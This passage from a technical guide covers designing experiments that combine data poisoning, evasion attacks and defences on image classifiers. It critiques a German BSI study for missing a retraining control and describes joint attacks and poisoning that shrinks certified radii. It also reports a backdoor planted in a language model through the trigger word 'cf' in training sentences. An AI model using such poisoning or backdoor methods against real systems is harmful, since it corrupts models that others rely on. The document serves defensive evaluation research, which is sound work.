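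Training takes much longer than evaluation. Suppose ordinary training takes one hour and an evaluation takes one minute. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about 11 hours, because each update to the weights needs ten extra passes through the network. Two of the five evasion defences use adversarial training, so the 675 models take 3,375 hours to train (405 models at one hour each and 270 at 11 hours each). All 24,975 evaluations take about 416 hours.

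The company can avoid much of that training by working in stages and reusing what each stage produces. A detector and image compression both work with an ordinary network, so one set of weights works for three of the five evasion defences. Pruning can start from a copy of the network trained on unfiltered data. This reuse cuts the number of training runs from 675 to 270 and the hours from 3,375 to 2,070, while still testing every configuration.

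Adversarial examples are harder to reuse than weights because an attacker who knows about the detector will try to get past it, so the company must run the evasion attack again for each defence. The 37 evaluations of one network are also not independent experiments, because they all depend on the same training run. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm trials in which one large field gets one kind of irrigation and its small plots get different fertilisers. Adding plots to the same field reveals little more about irrigation. Similarly, running another evasion attack takes little computation but doesn't replace training another network with a different seed.

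### Running all combinations or half of them

A full factorial design runs every combination. The table below shows one for three choices that are each on or off, with invented accuracies.

| Poisoned data | Evasion attack | Adversarial training | Accuracy | In the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.90 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.80 | |
| no | yes | no | 0.40 | |
| yes | yes | no | 0.10 | yes |
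| no | no | yes | 0.80 | |
| yes | no | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.55 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.30 | |

The eight runs are enough to calculate every effect. Together, the attacks lower accuracy by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, both with and without adversarial training. Averaged over all four attack conditions, adversarial training raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60. Each run contributes to every estimate, so a factorial design provides more information per run than changing one thing at a time.

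A fractional factorial design covers a planned subset of the combinations in the table. The four rows marked "yes" form a balanced half, in which each choice is on twice and off twice. In this half, however, adversarial training appears to raise average accuracy by 15 points, from 0.50 to 0.65. The two undefended runs have both attacks or neither, while each defended run has exactly one. Because the attacks reinforce each other when combined, they lower only the undefended average, and the difference looks like an effect of the defence.

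This is called confounding, and no analysis of those four runs can undo it. It is especially harmful here because the company wants to measure the interaction. Testing a larger fraction of the combinations reduces the problem. With five on-off choices, a suitable set of 16 of the 32 possible runs can separate all five individual effects from all ten pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among three or more choices are negligible. That assumption is risky when one choice is a defence, because a defence may work by weakening the interaction between two attacks.

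### Covering every pair

A covering array, a method from software testing, is a set of runs chosen so that every pair of settings appears together at least once. The four marked rows above happen to form one. If the company counts any accuracy below 0.20 as a failure, testing these rows reveals the failure under poisoning and evasion without adversarial training. It would not reveal a failure that occurred only when poisoning, evasion and adversarial training were all on.

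Kuhn, Kacker and Lei explain the method in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide that NIST published in 2010. The method relies on the observation that most software faults depend on only a few settings. In one NASA system, 67% of failures required only one particular setting, 93% required at most two, and 98% required at most three. Testing small combinations can therefore find most faults, and it needs few runs. Ten on-off choices have 1,024 combinations, but 13 runs can include every combination of settings for any three of those choices.

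Neural networks may not follow the same pattern. Software faults usually produce a clear failure, whereas a network's accuracy falls gradually. Attackers also look for the rare combination that does the most harm. In addition, a covering array isn't designed to estimate interactions. It may include poisoning with evasion in only one run, and a poor result in that run could come from the pair, from either attack alone or from an unlucky seed.

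For the company's programme, a covering array needs at least 185 of the 4,995 configurations, because each of the 37 evasion settings must be tested with each of the five evasion defences (37 × 5 = 185). This count doesn't include the computation needed to train models, so the company should first find the smallest set of *models* that covers every pair of training and defence choices. Fifteen are enough, as this table shows. Each cell gives the defence against poisoning and the task for one model.

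| Evasion defence | No poison | Backdoor | Clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none, signs | filtering, X-rays | pruning, skin |
| Detector | filtering, skin | pruning, signs | none, X-rays |
| Compression | pruning, X-rays | none, skin | filtering, signs |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | none, X-rays | filtering, skin | pruning, signs |
| Adversarial training, L2 | pruning, skin | none, signs | filtering, X-rays |

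The company can fit all 185 configurations onto these 15 models. Running all 37 evasion settings on each model instead takes 555 evaluations, about six extra hours at one minute each. The extra evaluations are worth running because every evasion setting is then tested with every *pair* of the other settings, which also covers many combinations of three.

The 15 models can help identify combinations to test, but they are a poor basis for conclusions. For example, the only model with both a backdoor and a detector also classifies road signs and uses pruning, so if it does badly, any of those choices could be responsible.

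### Searching for the worst cases

Both kinds of design fix the runs in advance. The Federal Office for Information Security's study proposes evolutionary search, which uses the results so far to choose the next runs. The tester tests a varied set of configurations, keeps the most harmful, changes them slightly or mixes their settings, and repeats.

"Most harmful" usually involves more than one criterion. An attack that reduces accuracy to 0.10 is less worrying if it needs a lot of poisoned data. The search therefore keeps the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beats on every criterion. Suppose the search has tried these four configurations.

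| Configuration | Poisoned images | Accuracy left | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.40 | yes |
| B | 200 | 0.25 | yes |
| C | 300 | 0.35 | no, B beats it on both |
| D | 500 | 0.10 | yes |

The next round would try variations on A, B and D, perhaps giving B a different trigger or combining D's evasion attack with A's poison. This can find bad cases that a grid would miss, particularly when settings such as trigger size vary continuously.

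The search reveals little about how common harmful configurations are. If 40 of the 100 configurations it tried were harmful, the share among all configurations could still be 1%, because the search targets harmful ones. A configuration that reaches the front also needs to be rerun with new seeds, like any worst case picked from noisy results. If every variation requires training a new network, the search may take more compute than the grid it replaces. It works best when many trials can use the same trained network, such as when the company is looking for the worst evasion attack on a model it already has.

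### Amulet

*Amulet*, the Python library mentioned earlier, handles part of this work. It groups its code by risk and supplies attacks, defences and measurements for each risk.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Defences included |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | altered inputs fool the model | adversarial training |
| Poisoning | tampered training data changes the model | outlier removal; ONION, for text |
| Model theft | someone copies the model, for example by training on its answers | fingerprinting, watermarking |
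| Membership inference | an attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | private training |
| Attribute inference | an attacker learns a hidden trait, such as a person's race | none |
| Data reconstruction | an attacker recovers training data | private training |
| Distribution inference | an attacker learns overall facts about the training data | none |
| Discrimination | the model treats groups of people differently | adversarial debiasing |

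Private training here means DP-SGD, which adds random noise and limits how much any one training example can change the weights. All the attacks and defences follow the same pattern, so a tester can swap one for another without rewriting the experiment. The library comes with image, tabular and text data and supports networks from small image classifiers to a three-billion-parameter language model. Its developers compared 11 other libraries and judged that none could measure how a defence affects a risk outside that defence's category.

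Their experiment on the language model shows why the choice of settings matters. The model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a label of the attacker's choice. The table shows the backdoor's average attack success rate over five repeats, with no defence and with private training at its stricter setting.

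| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

"Backdoor" in the company's list should be split into two or three settings with different amounts of poison, because a single amount wouldn't show which defences depend on it. Private training would appear to stop backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences but useless in one with only 3,367. *Amulet* attributes the difference to the limit on each example's influence, which does little once thousands of examples push the weights the same way. ONION, which deletes words that a language model rates as out of place, kept the attack's success rate between 7% and 8% however much poison there was.

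Another experiment shows the effect of leaving out a control. *Amulet* suggests that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, because copies often agreed with the original more closely as the training budget rose. However, the table of results includes no copy of an undefended model for comparison. A separate experiment in the same work does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals on 86.5% of images, while copies of adversarially trained models agreed on 78.9% to 86.8%. On census records, agreement was 99.1% without the defence and at most 98.3% with it. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but these numbers don't support the idea that adversarial training makes theft easier.

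*Amulet* in its current form could not run the company's programme. It includes only one evasion attack, so the company would have to add the other five or take them from a larger security library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It also can't yet apply two defences, such as adversarial training and private training, during the same training run. Its developers acknowledge that real systems often need this.

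### From access to confirmatory runs

The company could combine these methods as follows.

1. **List the attackers and their access.** For each person or group, write down whether they can change training data, labels or inputs, and whether they can see weights or answers. Include pairs of people who might cooperate. Remove any combination that needs access nobody has, and record why, since a new supplier or a public interface could make it possible.

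2. **Check each attack and defence separately.** Reproduce a published result first. *Amulet*'s developers did this for projected gradient descent and measured a robust accuracy of 3.8% on CIFAR-10, close to the published range of 0.8% to 3.5%. Then try several budgets and amounts of poison, and choose levels that do some damage without reducing accuracy to almost nothing. Keep attacks that turn out weak, because they may do more harm in combination.

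3. **Screen for trouble.** Train the 15 models once each and run all 37 evasion settings on them. Compare the results with what the separate tests predict and pick the pairs that look worst. One run per model can miss a real problem, so also keep any pair that the attackers on the list would find especially easy.

4. **Search around the worst pairs.** Vary the evasion attack on the networks already trained, and change the poison only where the first results justify more training.

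5. **Write down the final test before running it.** State the pairs, the scale for the interaction, the attacker's knowledge and the number of seeds.

6. **Run a small full factorial with new seeds.** For each pair, train networks on clean and poisoned data, with and without the defence. With ten seeds that is 40 networks, or 120 for three pairs. Test each on unaltered inputs and under the chosen evasion attack. If the interaction varied between seeds as much as in the earlier five-seed example, ten seeds would narrow the margin of error from about 9 points to 5.

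Not counting any extra poison tried in steps 2 and 4, the company would train 135 networks in steps 3 and 6, half the 270 in the staged version of the full programme. It would use ten seeds for the most important pairs, instead of five for everything, and run most of the rest only once as a screen. The company should publish the results for all three pairs, including any that show no interaction, and list the combinations it did not run.

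## A full example: the German Federal Office for Information Security's experiments

Chapter 3 of the German study applies evasion attacks, poisoning and defences to the same image classifiers. Four researchers at the company neurocat wrote it, and most of their experiments involve detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They conclude that poisoning makes a network more vulnerable to evasion attacks. However, their poisoned networks also went through ten extra rounds of training, which could explain the difference on its own.

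The agency, known by its German initials BSI, uses the study in its consulting and to develop criteria for evaluating AI systems, according to its web page on the work, *Project P464*.

### The networks and the pipeline

Every experiment uses ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Some of the networks classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The others classify X-rays as healthy, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity, which here means a lung infection other than COVID-19. A two-label version of the X-ray task only separates COVID-19 from the rest.

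Results on the two sets of images are hard to compare. CIFAR-10 has about three times as many images as the X-ray set, but they are 32 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the X-rays. The CIFAR-10 networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the X-ray networks were trained from scratch. If an attack works better on one set, any of these differences could be the reason.

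The experiments run in five stages:

1. Preparation: download the images and convert them to a common format.
2. Augmentation: vary the training images, for example by cropping and rotating them.
3. Training: train the classifier, with or without adversarial training, and train the detector.
4. Poisoning: create the poisoned images and retrain the classifier on data that includes them.
5. Evaluation: run the evasion attacks.

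The program Data Version Control tracks which results depend on which stage, so the testers can reuse a trained network for new evasion attacks. Poisoning happens in stage 4, after training, so any defence built in stage 3 is already complete by then.

### Fourteen methods, eight of them in the joint test

The testers picked different kinds of methods that had performed well in earlier publications. The last column shows which ones they used in their main test, which combined poisoning, evasion and defences.

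| Method | Type | How it works | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | evasion | takes one step in the direction that increases the network's error | yes |
| PGD | evasion | takes many such steps (projected gradient descent) | yes |
| AutoAttack | evasion | runs a set of attacks | yes |
| Carlini & Wagner | evasion | balances the size of the change against its effect | yes |
| Blind Spot | evasion | rescales and shifts the image before another attack | yes |
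| Orthogonal PGD | evasion | aims to fool a classifier and a detector together | no |
| FFGSM | defence against evasion | adversarial training with a one-step attack | yes |
| Matching Prediction Distributions | defence against evasion | detector | yes |
| Feature denoising | defence against evasion | adds filters inside the network | no |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | defence against evasion | alters each image at random before classification | no |
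| Bullseye Polytope | poisoning | clean-label | yes |
| Poison Frogs | poisoning | clean-label | no |
| Deep k-NN | defence against poisoning | discards training images that disagree with similar ones | no |
| Februus | defence against poisoning | removes triggers from inputs | no |

FFGSM is a fast form of adversarial training. Each attack during training starts from a small random change and takes a single step, so it needs much less computation than the ten-step attacks discussed earlier. The testers set its budget to 8/255 under L∞, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

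The detector uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild images so that the classifier makes the same predictions on the rebuilt version as on the original, so it is fitted to that particular classifier. After training, a large difference between the two sets of predictions suggests that the image is an adversarial example.

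The Federal Office for Information Security assumed that the evasion attacker can see the network's weights and that the poisoning attacker can't change labels. Both poisoning attacks use feature collision, altering COVID-19 X-rays so that the network misclassifies X-rays of healthy patients.

### The separate tests

The chapter addresses seven research questions. Five concern attack settings, the choice of norm and the choice of data, and two concern poisoning and evasion together.

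One of the five experiments tests whether a defence built for one norm helps against another. The testers trained a network with FFGSM under L∞, then attacked it with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack under both L∞ and L2, at several budgets. FFGSM training still helped under L2, but the detector did better throughout.

The L2 test may have been easier than it sounds. The agency judged that an L2 budget of 4 was the largest that would keep changes to these X-rays from being noticeable. If budgets refer to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a budget of 4 evenly over an X-ray's 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels changes each pixel by 4/√50,176 ≈ 0.018, or about 4.6 brightness levels. FFGSM had already trained the network on changes of up to 8 levels. An attacker could also use the whole budget to turn 16 pixels from black to white, which the training never covered. The result shows that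 some robustness transfers between norms, but not how robust the network is to changes concentrated on a few pixels.

The testers also added feature denoising to FFGSM, which brought no improvement. The agency concludes that combining defences can reduce their effect and advises caution. The advice is reasonable, but failing to improve on FFGSM alone is not the same as reducing its effect.

Deep k-NN, a defence against poisoning, recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially on the two-label task. Februus, another poisoning defence, made accuracy worse. The agency suggests that the poisoned images differed too little from the originals for Februus to clean them. A more basic problem is that Februus removes triggers, and these attacks don't use any.

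Another experiment varied the amount of training data. With only 5% of the data, the network's accuracy was about 50%, and evasion attacks lowered it only slightly. With more data, accuracy on clean images rose and accuracy under evasion fell. The agency warns against estimating robustness from a small sample. Its results support this warning, because a network with 50% accuracy may have learned little more than to call every patient healthy, though the agency doesn't give this reason. Of the thousand test X-rays for which it published full counts, 512 show healthy patients, so a network that always gave that answer would score 51.2% whatever an attacker did to the images.

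Poisoning, by contrast, reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every size of training set, and the agency concludes that more training data doesn't dilute a few poisoned images. But in its other poisoning experiments, the poisoned images were in a separate validation set used for retraining. If that was also the case here, a larger training set couldn't have diluted the poison, because the two sets were never mixed.

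### The joint result

In the main joint test, the testers used the four-label X-rays and varied three things: whether they used FFGSM or ordinary training, whether they added a detector, and whether they poisoned the training data with Bullseye Polytope. They ran five evasion attacks on the networks: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, and Carlini & Wagner with and without Blind Spot. Each attack had an L∞ budget of 8/255, though Blind Spot usually exceeded it.

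Without poisoning, FFGSM training kept accuracy above 60% under every attack, but poisoning removed almost all of its advantage. Accuracy was lowest when a detector was combined with poisoning, falling below 40% with or without FFGSM training. The Federal Office for Information Security infers that poisoned networks are more susceptible to evasion.

The undefended networks can provide little evidence for this because they had almost no accuracy left to lose. Even with a smaller L∞ budget of 5, every attack in a separate test reduced an undefended network's accuracy from above 80% to below 20%. Poisoning alone reduced it to 69%. Adding the two losses predicts a combined accuracy of at most 0.69 + 0.20 − 0.80 = 0.09, so even if every image were misclassified, the interaction could be no larger than 9 points. The remaining evidence comes from the two FFGSM networks without a detector, one poisoned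 and one not, which show a large, reinforcing interaction on the additive scale.

The figure of 60% also needs care, because the FFGSM network tends to label patients healthy. On its thousand test images, it labelled 680 patients healthy and found only 9 of the 176 with COVID-19. If the evasion tests used the same mix of patients, 60% is only about 9 points better than labelling everybody healthy, so some of the network's robustness may simply come from this tendency. Accuracy under attack for each label would show how much.

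The detector's poor result probably has little to do with the poisoned data. In one experiment, repeated with five random seeds, the testers poisoned networks for CIFAR-10 and both X-ray tasks and then added either FFGSM or the detector. The detector lowered accuracy far more than FFGSM did on all three tasks. The agency's explanation is that the autoencoder had learned to match the original classifier, and poisoning had produced a different one. Any retraining, even on clean images, would create the same mismatch.

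### The missing control

To poison a network, the testers retrained it for ten epochs, or passes, through the validation images, which included poisoned ones. The unpoisoned networks had no such retraining, so the two groups differ in the amount of training and the images used in it, as well as in the poison. The agency doesn't report retraining any network on clean validation images, so readers can't tell how much of any difference between the groups the poison caused.

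The gap matters most for FFGSM. The testers applied this defence first, on unpoisoned data, and do not report using adversarial examples in the retraining. Ten epochs of ordinary training could have reduced the robustness gained from FFGSM.

Earlier research had shown this happening without any poison. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, and retrained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty to keep its internal representations close to the original's. The results depended on the strength of the penalty.

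| Retraining on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole network, almost no penalty | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| whole network, strong penalty | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| last layer only | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With almost no penalty, retraining raised clean accuracy and destroyed nearly all the robustness. But the network also had to learn a new task. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a robust CIFAR-10 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a weak penalty, its robust accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 45.3%. In another experiment, they used the same images without a penalty, and reset and retrained progressively more of the network, starting from its final layers. Robustness survived when they reset only the final layers, but dropped suddenly when they reset more.

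The German testers used new X-rays of the same kind as before, with the same labels and no reported penalty. This is less drastic than changing the task, and they didn't reset any layers, so retraining alone could have caused anything from a slight loss to a nearly total one.

The length of retraining matters too. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked 231 image models while retraining them on clean data. On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, robust accuracy typically rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%. These models had no adversarial training beforehand, so the numbers don't transfer to FFGSM. But a control must still run for the same number of steps as the poisoned network, because stopping earlier could change the result.

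Retraining seems to me more likely to be the main cause, because there was so little poison. The joint test used ten poisoned images, all correctly labelled, with no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels. To be the main cause, they would have had to weaken the network's resistance across a whole test set of X-rays, which the attack isn't designed to do.

### Recounting the labels

The Federal Office for Information Security published full counts for seven X-ray networks, each tested on 1,000 unaltered images. Weighted F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each label, and gives common labels more weight.

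| Training | Poisoning (iterations) | Correct, of 1,000 | COVID-19 found, of 176 | Healthy called COVID-19, of 512 | Lung opacity called COVID-19, of 269 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 800 | 109 | 22 | 10 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary | Bullseye Polytope (60) | 689 | 97 | 61 | 29 | 0.690 |
| Ordinary | Bullseye Polytope (40) | 425 | 128 | 247 | 164 | 0.414 |
| Ordinary | Poison Frogs (20) | 589 | 133 | 141 | 132 | 0.60 |
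| FFGSM | none | 717 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.657 |
| FFGSM | Bullseye Polytope (60) | 719 | 121 | 36 | 60 | 0.710 |
| FFGSM | Poison Frogs (60) | 698 | 122 | 86 | 40 | 0.707 |

The agency prints an F1 of 0.68 for the undefended network with Poison Frogs, but its counts give about 0.60.

The joint test used 60 iterations and ten images, the same settings as the undefended run that the agency labels unsuccessful. If the poison was that weak, it is even harder to attribute the collapse in robust accuracy to it. But the label is questionable. The agency counts an attack as successful if the network gives more COVID-19 labels and fewer healthy ones. In the undefended run, COVID-19 labels rose from 142 to 188 and healthy labels fell from 546 to 492, so the attack had some of the intended effect.

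With FFGSM, Bullseye Polytope added the 211 COVID-19 labels discussed earlier, of which 112 were correct. Another 59 went to patients with lung opacity, 5 to patients with viral pneumonia, and only 35 to healthy patients, the group the attack targeted. F1 rose from 0.657 to 0.710, so the attack improved the diagnosis overall.

The two poisoned FFGSM networks found 121 and 122 of the COVID-19 patients, although they had different poisons. The unpoisoned FFGSM network found 9. Both changes would make sense if ordinary retraining had undone FFGSM's tendency to underdiagnose COVID-19. Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar loss of robustness and gain in clean accuracy.

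Even the "successful" attack, with 40 iterations, looks more like general damage than a targeted attack. The poisoned network wrongly classified 48% of healthy patients as COVID-19 cases, but it did the same to 61% of patients with lung opacity. Without poisoning, both rates were about 4%.

These counts are also a poor measure of a targeted attack. Feature collision could succeed on all ten of its target images without affecting anyone else's diagnosis, and the totals for the whole test set would hardly change.

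### Why the effect of adversarial training remains unclear

The last research question is whether defences against evasion change the success of poisoning. The agency compared the poisoned FFGSM network with two undefended networks poisoned with Bullseye Polytope. The attack did more damage to one of them than to the FFGSM network and less to the other, so the agency called the effect of adversarial training inconclusive.

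The comparison is inconclusive even when the settings match. At 60 iterations and ten images, the number of healthy patients classified as COVID-19 cases rose by 35 with FFGSM and by 39 without it. If we treat the four networks' test results as independent samples, the standard error of that four-patient difference is about 10 patients, even before allowing for the attack's unreliability.

For Poison Frogs, the increases were 85 with FFGSM and 119 without. But the attack ran for 60 iterations on the FFGSM network and only 20 on the undefended one, so the difference could be due to the defence, the attack's settings, or both.

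### Defence first, then poison

The Federal Office for Information Security defended its model first and poisoned it afterwards. It calls this order arbitrary and leaves other orders to future work. The two orders represent different attackers. For example, a hospital might adversarially train a classifier and later update it with new X-rays, some of which an attacker has poisoned. This matches the order the Office tested. Poisoning first would instead represent an attacker who had tampered with the hospital's original collection before adversarial training began.

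Adversarial training processes the poisoned images only in the second case. It could then weaken their effect or spread the damage by making the network learn from altered copies of them. The German experiments can't show which happens, because FFGSM training had finished before the poison was added. They test whether the effects of adversarial training survive later retraining on poisoned data.

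The testers also didn't report an adaptive attack on the detector. They list Orthogonal PGD among their methods but give no result for it. The agency acknowledges that its measure of accuracy under attack "systematically underestimates" attackers who adapt. The detector's lead over FFGSM in the test of different norms may therefore shrink or disappear once an attacker adapts to the detector.

### The cells a repeat would need

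A repeat could keep the agency's X-rays, network and attacks. This table lists the networks it would need for each random seed.

| Network | First training | Retraining | In the German study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | none | yes |
| 2 | ordinary | clean images | no |
| 3 | ordinary | poisoned images | yes |
| 4 | FFGSM | none | yes |
| 5 | FFGSM | clean images | no |
| 6 | FFGSM | poisoned images | yes |
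| 7 | FFGSM | clean images, with FFGSM | no |
| 8 | FFGSM | poisoned images, with FFGSM | no |
| 9 | ordinary, on poisoned data | none | no |
| 10 | FFGSM, on poisoned data | none | no |

Networks 2 and 5 are the missing controls. Because the attack leaves labels alone, the tester can make an exact control by using the same retraining images in the same order, with the ten altered ones restored to their originals. Writing $r$ for a network's robust accuracy, the loss in the German study then splits into two parts:

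$$r_4 - r_6 = (r_4 - r_5) + (r_5 - r_6)$$

The first bracket is the drop caused by retraining and the second is the drop caused by the poison. Suppose $r_4$ is 0.62 and $r_6$ is 0.20. If $r_5$ is 0.23, the poison accounts for 3 of the 42 points lost. If $r_5$ is 0.60, the poison accounts for 40. To calculate an interaction between poisoning and evasion, the tester should compare network 6 with network 5, not network 4.

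Networks 7 and 8 show what happens if the hospital keeps its defence running during the update. One-step adversarial training can suddenly fail, leaving a network able to resist one-step attacks but not longer ones. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports this failure when FGSM was used to retrain a whole network at a budget of 16, where robust accuracy was 10 points lower than with PGD training. It didn't happen at any budget tried when only the last layer was retrained. A tester should therefore run PGD on networks 7 and 8 after each epoch, to avoid mistaking this failure for an effect of the poison.

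Networks 9 and 10 reverse the order, with networks 1 and 4 as their clean counterparts. They need a stronger version of the attack because the software used in the German study designs its poison without substitute networks, and a poison fitted to one network's representations may not work on another trained from scratch. The tester should also decide whether to keep the number of poisoned images at ten or keep their share of the data the same, since the original training set may be much larger than the validation set.

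To evaluate the detector, the tester can reuse networks 2, 3, 5 and 6. The tester needs to test each network with the old autoencoder and with one refitted after retraining, under both ordinary evasion attacks and Orthogonal PGD. The tester should report how rejected images count towards accuracy and how many unaltered X-rays the detector rejects.

A pilot should first find poisoning settings that reliably make the network misclassify the chosen images, and an evasion budget that leaves the undefended network's accuracy well above zero. Each seed then requires training four networks in full (1, 4, 9 and 10) and six shorter rounds of retraining. A tester who can add only one network to the German experiments should choose network 5, which takes ten epochs of retraining per seed.

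## Testing poisoning and evasion against the same model

Evasion pushes a picture across a decision boundary, while poisoning moves the boundary. In a simple case, an evasion attacker can move any stop sign 3 units towards the boundary, and a poisoner can move the boundary 2 units closer to every stop sign. Which attacks get a sign misclassified then depends only on its original distance from the boundary.

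| Original distance | Poisoning | Evasion | Both | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | right | right | wrong | +1 |
| over 5 | right | right | right | 0 |

The additive interaction I is the share of signs 3 to 5 units away minus the share less than 2 units away. If those shares are 25% and 10%, I is +0.15 and the attacks are reinforcing; if they are reversed, I is −0.15 and the attacks are offsetting. The two movements add up in both cases, so the sign of I depends on where the stop signs lie, and a different evasion budget could reverse it. A tester can measure how far poisoning moved the boundary, whatever the budget, by finding the smallest change that flips each picture's label on the clean network and on the poisoned one, then taking the difference.

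Real models' decision boundaries curve through thousands of dimensions, and poisoning seldom shifts them evenly. Targeted poisoning may push the boundary outward around one stop sign and leave it unchanged elsewhere. An average over the whole test set can hide such a local change.

### An attack that plans both movements

The joint attack by Pang and colleagues treats the two movements as one problem. The attacker looks for an altered picture $x$ and network weights $\theta$ that together make this sum as small as possible:

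$$\min_{x,\,\theta}\; \ell(x, t; \theta) + \lambda\, \ell_f(x) + \nu\, \ell_s(\theta)$$

The first term measures efficacy and is small when the network confidently gives the picture the attacker's label $t$. The second measures loss of fidelity, meaning how much the picture has changed. The third measures loss of specificity, meaning how many other pictures get a different label because of the poisoning. The attacker sets $\lambda$ and $\nu$ according to how much each side effect matters.

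Ordinary attacks are special cases of the joint attack. Keeping the weights fixed gives an evasion attack, keeping the picture fixed gives targeted poisoning, and using the same change for every picture gives a backdoor. In the joint attack, the best picture and the best weights depend on each other, so the attack alternates between changing the picture and changing the weights.

This attacker has more power than a stranger who posts a few photographs online. The attacker retrains the network with enough copies of the altered picture to fill half a batch, the group of examples used for each update to the weights, and then passes on the finished network. The results therefore apply best to a company that downloads a pretrained network from an untrustworthy source.

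Pang and colleagues ran the attack on four image datasets, using ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. From each dataset they took 1,000 random test images as targets and chose a random label for the attacker to aim for on each one. The last column below shows how much accuracy on other images fell when poisoning alone made the network 90% confident in the attacker's label.

| Images | Labels | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy lost (points) |
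|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet18 | 95.23% | 0.12 |
| Part of ImageNet | 20 | ResNet18 | 94.56% | 3.83 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | ResNet101 | 88.18% | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | ResNet18 | 99.12% | 0.27 |

On traffic signs, adding a small change to the picture let the attacker cut poisoning's harm to other pictures by more than 48% while keeping the same confidence. The change was only 5% of what evasion alone would have needed. The absolute reduction was only about 0.13 of a percentage point, because poisoning alone did so little harm to other signs. The reduction could matter more on the ImageNet pictures, where poisoning did more harm.

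Pang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Poisoning alone has to make the boundary bulge far enough to enclose the target picture, and any other pictures inside the bulge change label too. If evasion moves the target part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter. By their formula, the volume of a shallow bulge is proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$, where $h$ is its height and $d$ the number of dimensions. Reducing the height by a tenth removes 19% of the volume in three dimensions and 93% in fifty. The derivation assumes two labels, a boundary that starts out flat, and pictures spread evenly near it. It also assumes that the poisoner knows where the altered picture will end up, so it explains attacks planned together.

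The skin-lesion figures given earlier (confidence of about 0.25 with evasion, 0.4 with poisoning and more than 0.8 with both) are reinforcing on the additive scale. But confidence can't go above 1 or below 0, so the same push has a larger effect in the middle of the range than near the ends. Odds avoid this problem. Suppose the network's confidence in the attacker's label was 0.05 before any attack, which is odds of 1 to 19. Evasion raises the odds to 1 to 3, and poisoning raises them to 2 to 3. If each attack multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the two together give

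$$\frac{(1/3) \times (2/3)}{1/19} \approx 4.2$$

or a confidence of 0.81. That is close to the joint result, with no interaction on this scale. The starting confidence is invented and the published figures are averages over many pictures, so this is only a rough check. It does show that a jump from 0.4 to 0.8 needn't mean that either attack made the other stronger.

The figures also can't show how much of the gain came from planning. Another experiment by Pang and colleagues comes closer. It compared TrojanNN, a backdoor attack that fixes its trigger and then retrains the network to respond to it, with a version that keeps adjusting both the trigger and the network. With the same trigger size and transparency, the coordinated version's success rate was 39 percentage points higher on traffic signs. In another setting, on CIFAR-10, it was 36 points higher.

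Even the ordinary TrojanNN attacker trains the network on the trigger that the attack will use, so these gaps measure the gain from closer coordination. Two unconnected attackers would coordinate less than either version does. Pang and colleagues show that one attacker with access to both the network and its inputs gains a great deal by coordinating, but they don't show whether unconnected attacks reinforce each other at all.

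### Poison that shrinks the certified radius

Poisoning can also weaken a guarantee against evasion without changing the label of any test picture. Randomised smoothing, a widely used certification method, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The clearer the majority, the larger the certified radius:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

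Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of copies that get the most common and second most common labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the copies of a stop sign "stop" and the other 10% "speed limit", the radius is 0.32. If poisoning changes the split to 80% and 20%, the radius falls to 0.21. The network still answers "stop", so a test of clean accuracy would not detect that the guaranteed radius has shrunk by a third.

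*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that does this. The attacker makes small changes to training pictures of one class and leaves their labels correct. A two-level calculation determines the changes. The inner level predicts the network the company would get by training on the poisoned data with a robust method, and the outer level adjusts the poison to make that network's average certified radius on the chosen class as small as possible.

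On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the average radius of the chosen class by more than 30%. It worked when the company trained its network from scratch. Poison built against one training method or network design also harmed networks that used others.

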